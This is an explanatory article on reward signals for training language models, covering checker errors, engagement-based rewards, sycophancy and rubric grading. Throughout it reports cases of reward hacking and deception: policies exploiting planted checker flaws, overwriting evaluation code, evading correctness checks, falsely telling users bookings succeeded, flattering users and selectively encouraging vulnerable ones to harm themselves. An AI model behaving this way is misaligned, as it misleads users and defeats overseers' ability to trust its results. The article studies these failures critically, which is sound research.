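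Turtel and colleagues also found that standard GRPO made the model overconfident. With standard GRPO, 39% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the policy writes two forecasts, 68% and 72%. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.024. If it doesn't, the lower forecast scores better by 0.056. These differences cancel on average, because 0.7 × 0.024 and 0.3 × 0.056 both equal 0.0168, so training leaves the forecasts centred on 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap, which in effect turns the measured reward back into a ranking. The higher forecast now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, so training pushes the forecasts up, and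 by the same reasoning it keeps pushing until they reach 100%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove a version of this for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favourite outcome was correct. A test that only asked which outcome the model thought most likely would have missed the damage. Without the division, they trained a larger model that searches for its own evidence, and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (With several outcomes, the squared errors add up, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

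However, forecasting rewards are slow and noisy. Many questions take weeks or months to resolve, and Turtel and colleagues could use each one only once, because on a second pass the model would have partly memorised what happened. If an event's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 60% still scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event doesn't happen, 30% of the time. It takes about 340 such questions for the 70% forecast's lead to reach twice its standard error.

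### When the checker is wrong

An automatic checker can reject a correct response, which is a false negative, or accept a wrong one, which is a false positive. Call the rates of these errors $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare maths answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On a set of 500 problems, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ was 0.50.

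Small choices in how a developer sets up a checker can greatly affect its accuracy. Four set-ups of widely used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2. Test suites for code more often err by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for one popular set of problems passed 15% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those programs turned out to be wrong.

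Training can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. A Qwen model's accuracy on the same 500 problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

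Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this, and its final real accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word triggered the error only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Something similar has happened without a planted error. One AI judge tended to approve responses that began like reasoning, and a policy trained against it ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

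As with human raters, random errors slow learning and systematic errors misdirect it. A checking program makes the same mistake on every response with the same feature, so nearly all its errors are systematic and will misdirect learning if the policy can produce responses that trigger them.

Most of the evidence that training tolerates random error comes from one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's maths accuracy by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards, but they did little for other model families or harmed them. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. In either case, its improvement under random rewards is weak evidence of how much checker error training can tolerate.

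Developers can correct for some checker errors. Cai and colleagues send a sample of rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion, use the results to estimate the false-negative rate, and adjust the training signal. With a checker that wrongly rejected certain formats, this raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so it wouldn't stop a policy from exploiting a word like "python". Making the checker more accurate doesn't always help either. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that the AI graders that agreed most with a stronger judge didn't reliably train the best policies, although very weak graders did harm.

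### High scores without good work

Research on this problem began with learned rewards. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised responses against the smaller models. As they optimised harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

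When they simply picked the best of many responses, the large model's score followed the curve

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and has disappeared by $d=\alpha/\beta$. Stopping early, as DeepSeek did with R1's preference rewards, is one way to stay near the peak.

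A policy can also exploit the gap between what a program measures and what its developer wants. In a mild case, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write code with machine-checked proofs of correctness, using a reward with partial credit. The average reward on new problems peaked at 0.581 and later fell to 0.539, while the reward on training problems reached 0.752. Gupta and Joshi describe a more serious case, in which Wu and Tang let a policy overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end, the policy cheated in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its solutions worked.

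Systems can cheat on measurements of speed in the same way. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system for writing fast code for graphics processors and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. The system found this exploit by searching for high-scoring programs, without retraining the language model that wrote them.

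During a test, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons, warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people.

Once someone notices the cheating, developers can often repair an automatic check, whereas a bias shared by thousands of human labels is hard to find and harder to remove. In one set of tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, better protection of the grading programs cut cheating from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. In another, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. These repairs only cover tricks that someone has already found, so they have to continue as policies improve.

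### Tasks without an objective answer

Many people concluded from R1 that this kind of training works only when there is an objectively correct answer. An expert quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* says only that reinforcement learning suits maths and code better than human preferences, because preferences are subjective. *What Broke & Why* also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked.

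The strict version of the claim is wrong. GRPO requires a number for each response and works the same way whether the number comes from a test suite or a reward model. R1 and the Nemotron models were trained on both. In forecasting, the outcome is objective even though it isn't available when the model answers and doesn't make any single answer right or wrong.

The weaker claim that developers can train harder and for longer against a good automatic check is more plausible. R1's 400 steps of preference training support it. *GSAR* (2026) directly compares two ways of training the same model to operate an Android phone. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 32.8% when programs checked the state of the phone, but only to 30.2% when a model judged each step. The benchmark has only 116 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

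If checked rewards do work better, the kind of data developers should collect depends on why. DeepSeek's explanation is that policies hack reward models, in which case more accurate reward models should allow longer training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the data, since comparisons record only the order of responses and raters may penalise useful backtracking. For tasks such as planning a trip or researching a report, they want people to score responses on a meaningful scale. R1's results don't show which explanation is right, because its helpfulness rewards came from a reward model that was both open to hacking and trained only on comparisons.

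## Chatbots trained on what users do

A company that runs a chatbot can count every message its users send, but it can't tell from the count whether the conversations helped them. A user may keep typing because the chatbot is helpful, or because it still hasn't answered the question. A program that checks maths answers measures something very close to what the developer wants. Continued conversations, thumbs-ups and return visits are just as easy to record, but developers need separate evidence that they correlate with benefit to the user.

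### Rewarding conversations that continue

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) turned three kinds of user behaviour on the app into yes-or-no labels. Depending on the label, a response counted as good if the user sent more messages afterwards, didn't press the button for a different response, or gave it enough stars out of four. A small language model learned to predict one of these labels, or a combination, from the conversation so far.

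The chatbot wrote four responses to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. The researchers didn't use reinforcement learning. In a 30-day test, separate groups of new users got different reward models. The table compares each group with users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a different response | Users still active on day 30 |
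|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Combining the two labels gave the best retention, but each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the lead over the second row could be due to chance.

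Star ratings were less useful, because 84% of rated responses got all four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a response would get four stars hardly changed conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5 points), while one that predicted whether it would get at least three raised it by 9.8%. This suggests that avoiding bad responses mattered more than finding excellent ones.

User behaviour also depends on more than the text. When Irvine and colleagues delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. They did not measure whether users were better off for talking longer or coming back more often.

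### Learning from love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction, and they do this for about one response in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as their measure partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. If the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, those odds were 8% higher. This is only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and return, in which case earning more hearts wouldn't make users more likely to return.

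The team trained a reward model on a million responses, labelled 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 otherwise. Each label applies to a single response, so there are no pairs to rank. To see how much this matters, they took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it 1 if raters had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on both responses, and the gap shrank with more data.

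They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on three rewards: helpfulness and safety, both learned from annotators' comparisons, and the predicted chance of a heart. Three versions differed only in how much weight the heart prediction received, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
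| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but both got worse. They report a 16% loss of helpfulness, a percentage that means little because a Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary zero. The score fell by 0.25, which means that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, annotators would prefer the original version's response to the 0.3 version's about 56% of the time.

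The gain in hearts is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.7% to 19% for the smaller gain, and they treat every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

The new policies were more cheerful, but they often said goodbye too soon. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore gave higher scores to responses with farewells, and the policies learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the policy trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "bye" turn after turn.

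Unlike most reward hacking, Meta's training largely achieved its aim, since the average score rose by 33% and real love reactions rose by 28%. The mistake was choosing love reactions as the aim. Both Meta and Chai took their measure as a sign of satisfaction, but Chai's reward favoured responses that kept people talking, while Meta's favoured responses that closed the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

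On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also thinks the ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

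A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest response scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest response leads by 0.4 points, but with 60%, the flattering one leads by 0.2.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it now calls wrong. If training on users' approval had caused the flattery, a trial that relied on their approval was unlikely to reveal it.

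OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes, and it gives no figures for how much the flattery increased. The account is good evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence about how much of the fault came from training on that approval.

### Approval and benefit

Other research has measured the gap between what users approve of and what helps them. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who gave 11 AI models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a non-affirming chatbot. People trusted and preferred the affirming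 chatbot, although it made them less willing to apologise.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgments and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-ups than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the message was written would not have reflected that regret.

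Returning to a reward model based on judgments of quality wouldn't necessarily fix this. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it too sometimes scored the riskier response higher. They also point out that users' approval may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

### Simulated users who can be manipulated

For ethical reasons, researchers can't easily train a chatbot to manipulate real people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues therefore used language models to play the users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a Llama model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

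In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to do that. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

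The researchers then made only some of the users in the second task easy to manipulate. Even when these made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving the rest sensible advice.

Training on thumbs-up ratings can reward harmful advice even when few users are vulnerable to it. Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to harmful advice 90% of the time and to good advice 30% of the time, while for everyone else the rates are 5% and 80%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice earns a thumbs-up 79.0% of the time. Giving harmful advice to only the vulnerable users raises this to 80.2%, which would look like a small improvement to a company testing the chatbot.

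Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up to three-quarters of the training examples. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change in the manipulative models.

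The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They also acknowledge that one task's setup was unrealistic. But they do show that a low average rate of bad feedback offers little protection if the chatbot can tell which users give it.

### Competing for sales, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined whether misleading content can emerge when the experimenters have not designed the audience to reward harm. El and Zou had two language models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 members of the public and chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama to imitate the versions that the majority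 preferred and to predict what the audience thought of both.

The table shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version (50% is a tie) and the share of texts that GPT-4o classified as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
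| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The misleading share rose in five of the six cases, but some of the rises are tiny. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so the number of misleading sales pitches from Llama rose only from about 23 to 27, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise in Qwen's misleading social media posts, from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more popular and less misleading, so gains in popularity don't always come with more misleading content.

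The paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain with the other model's harm.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulated audience had predicted. But neither audience faced the consequences of its choice. In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A customer who received a case made of something else could return it, and a reward that counted returns would penalise the false claim.

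### Combining several measures

Supporters of training on behaviour argue that paid raters are a poor substitute for users. Han and colleagues point out that raters follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and circumstances. Behavioural data also covers millions of people at little cost. Paid raters have biases of their own, including favouring agreement. Commercial incentives may help too. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* editor's argument that AI companies' customers usually want accurate information, often for important business decisions.

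Developers can also combine behaviour with other measures, using one to catch the faults of another. The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from Meta's social chatbots, which play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward because data on user behaviour remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They fitted this reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. They also tried five kinds of user behaviour and kept two, whether the user replied within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. They used these two to select examples for the policy to imitate, and they consider how to use them well in reinforcement learning an open question.

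Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement in week-long trials. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. Some of the improvement came from new features, such as image generation.

Version 12 was the exception. Its responses scored higher on the reward model than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from the public, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In the live trial, the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again.

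This is good evidence that a second measure can reveal when a policy is exploiting the first. It doesn't show how much the behavioural data contributed, because the team didn't release a version trained without it for comparison. More importantly, the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the live trials also measured engagement. If engagement is sometimes bad for people, none of these measures would show it. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the GPT-4o episode is a reason to check how much of the increase was flattery.

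Developers can also make some measures pass-or-fail. *SAGE* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developers improve its written instructions instead of retraining the model. They reject any new instructions that do worse on tests of safety or flattery, and judge the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. A large gain in retention therefore can't make up for a loss of safety, as it can when developers add rewards together. But this protection depends on the tests catching harmful behavior, and Williams and colleagues' manipulative chatbots often passed the tests they were given.

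Ash's developers at least have evidence that people who use it more improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. *SAGE* cites this as a reason to accept retention as a substitute for measured health. But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep using an app. Even if using Ash does help, extra visits prompted by more appealing instructions might not.

Users' behaviour is probably a better guide when they have a definite job to finish. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding assistant on how users respond to its edits. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of the edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The assistant also learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands and asking needless questions instead of editing. Cursor says it catches unwanted behaviour through monitoring and changes the reward to correct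 it.

For personal advice, *Position* (2026) proposes measuring later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. After the April update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These measures are closer to whether users benefit, but they are hard to train on. Han and colleagues warn that even retention is difficult to predict from individual responses, and regret depends on even more factors unrelated to the chatbot. Developers would also have to ask users whether they regret a decision, so the measure would still be an opinion, though one given after seeing how the advice turned out.

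## Scoring tasks that have no automatic measure

Asking users later whether they regret a decision is slow, and for many requests nobody records how things turned out. A user who gets advice about changing jobs may not know for years whether it was good, and a research report can be shallow without failing any test. Developers have instead tried showing raters a simulated consequence before they judge, or breaking the judgment into written criteria and adding up the results.

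### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. A chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) shows the rater what the user did with the advice and what happened next. Real consequences take time to appear and can hurt people, so a language model simulates them.

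Their main test is an online shop. A customer has one absolute requirement and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer can't. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and are priced at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and the other 0.77.

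During training, Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and judged which of two shops' chatbots was better. In one version it judged right after the conversations, and in the other it first learned whether its purchase met the requirement. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated customer judged | Satisfaction | True benefit |
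|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Almost all the customers in the first row were delighted with the service, but at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable, because the average value of their purchases was −0.71 and no purchase is worth less than −1.

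Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people and randomly gave each of them one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate judgments and the other on hindsight judgments. After deciding what to buy, people rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
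|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have seen no difference between the two chatbots. The experiment had only ten shopping scenarios and participants did not spend their own money, but the gap in benefit is much too large to be due to chance.

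Both versions used comparative judgments for training, and neither used regression. The improvement came entirely from changing what the rater knew.

### How far to trust the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This is right about false claims, but the chatbot still influences which decision gets simulated. If the simulator overestimates how often new restaurants succeed, the chatbot can earn a high reward by talking users into opening restaurants. The simulator is then a reward model with a systematic error, which the chatbot will learn to exploit with further training.

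In the shop, a simulator only has to check whether a product has a listed feature. The smaller simulator's good result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the method would work for career or health advice, where nobody has a table of the right answers.

The rater also has to see the right consequences. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but didn't learn that they had missed a cheaper one.

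Some consequences come too late for the simulation to include. Suppose each step into the future counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the benefit at any step can vary by at most $R$. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in total benefit between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 9 when the rater sees only the first step and falls to 0.05 when the rater sees 50 more. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is still 60 after those 50 extra steps. Advice with lasting effects therefore needs a long simulation, which gives errors more time to build up.

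Simulated users are another weakness. Liang and colleagues' simulated customer chose the same shop as most people in all ten scenarios they checked, but the choices were simple. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks.

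### Turning a checklist into a number

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether the response meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these verdicts into a reward by dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

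Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake, which they call a pitfall, earned 0.9. With these weights, a rubric for planning a day out with a wheelchair user might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
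| Uses only wheelchair-accessible stops | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Stays within the budget | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives travel times between stops | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a restaurant | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids places that are closed that day | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.2/3.6 = 0.61 | 2.6/3.6 = 0.72 |

Plan B wins, although the wheelchair user can't follow it. If accessibility had a weight of 2.0, plan A would win by 0.70 to 0.57 on the same verdicts. Plan A would win at any accessibility weight above 1.4, the combined weight of the budget and travel times.

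The yes-or-no verdicts can't supply the weights, so somebody has to decide how many minor virtues make up for one serious fault. Choosing equal weights is also a decision about this. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

People aren't especially good at judging how much each criterion in a rubric should count. For *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), five people rated how necessary each criterion was in 60 rubrics written by experts. In the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the correlation between the experts' weights and the five people's ratings averaged only about 0.2, and in ten it was negative. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that a benchmark's official weights gave worse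 results than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two.

Developers could instead ask users to put a price on each criterion, as Whitfill and Slocum did for whole responses. As with pass-or-fail checks, the reward still wouldn't reflect how much each prompt matters, because the formula divides by the total weight, which gives every prompt a maximum reward of 1.

### How doctors wrote and checked HealthBench

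The best-known source of rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test chatbots on health questions. It has 5,000 conversations, most of them written by language models, and 48,562 criteria. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that the criteria came from 262 physicians in 60 countries, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that the physicians' work took 11 months.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another, so different rubrics may follow different standards.

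OpenAI checked whether responses met the criteria, not whether the points were right. The check used 34 standard criteria that several physicians had agreed on. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases. Nearly all the cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two graders would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36.

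Differences between physicians, including how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so yes-or-no criteria seem to avoid much of the trouble that arises when each rater scores on a private scale. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Clearer prompts should therefore reduce some of the noise, although the distinction between these cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

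OpenAI's grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but that doesn't establish that either was right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) demonstrate this in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* with 5,105 verdicts on whether a response was factually accurate. GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 66.2% of cases. Even if all these unanimous verdicts were correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%, depending on how often it was right in the other cases.

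HealthBench's numerical scores summarise physicians' opinions of responses and don't measure whether patients recover. Training on them therefore tests whether detailed, weighted opinions work better than simple ones.

### What training on rubrics achieves

Gunjal and colleagues ran this test on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, using different information in each version.

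| What the grader saw besides the response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone raised the score by 8 points, which is good evidence that written criteria help a weak grader. But a reference answer alone helped almost as much. A gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts is too small to support the paper's claim that even its weakest rubric method significantly beats grading against a reference answer. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from good answers.

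In the paper's main experiments, letting the language-model grader weigh the criteria worked better than using fixed weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. This avoids setting poor weights by hand, but the model's own weighting is hidden. The rubric-trained model also improved on multiple-choice science questions, which are scored without a grader's judgment.

The most direct evidence that people like the results comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), human experts preferred the rubric-trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of judgments, with a margin of error of about 5 points. They also judged that its plans met 79.8% of the criteria, compared with 73.8% for the original model's.

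Several later methods write or revise the rubric more carefully. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases each rubric on evidence from a search, and reports competitive results for 8-billion-parameter models with only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. Training became unstable when the model generated its own rubrics for too long. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, changes the criteria during training because a fixed list can't cover everything the policy might find or do.

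*MetaRubric* (2026) raised a model's score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 8.83 to 13.02 by revising the rubric during training. Restarting training with the finished rubric gave only 9.04, so the benefit came from adjusting the criteria to the policy's current mistakes. A reward based on a changing rubric is useful for training but is a poor measure of progress, since a score of 0.7 early in training may not mean the same as 0.7 later.

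### High rubric scores and worse answers

A policy can raise its rubric score by exploiting the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. On medical questions, the weak grader's judgments matched the panel's on 83% of criteria and the strong grader's on 92%.

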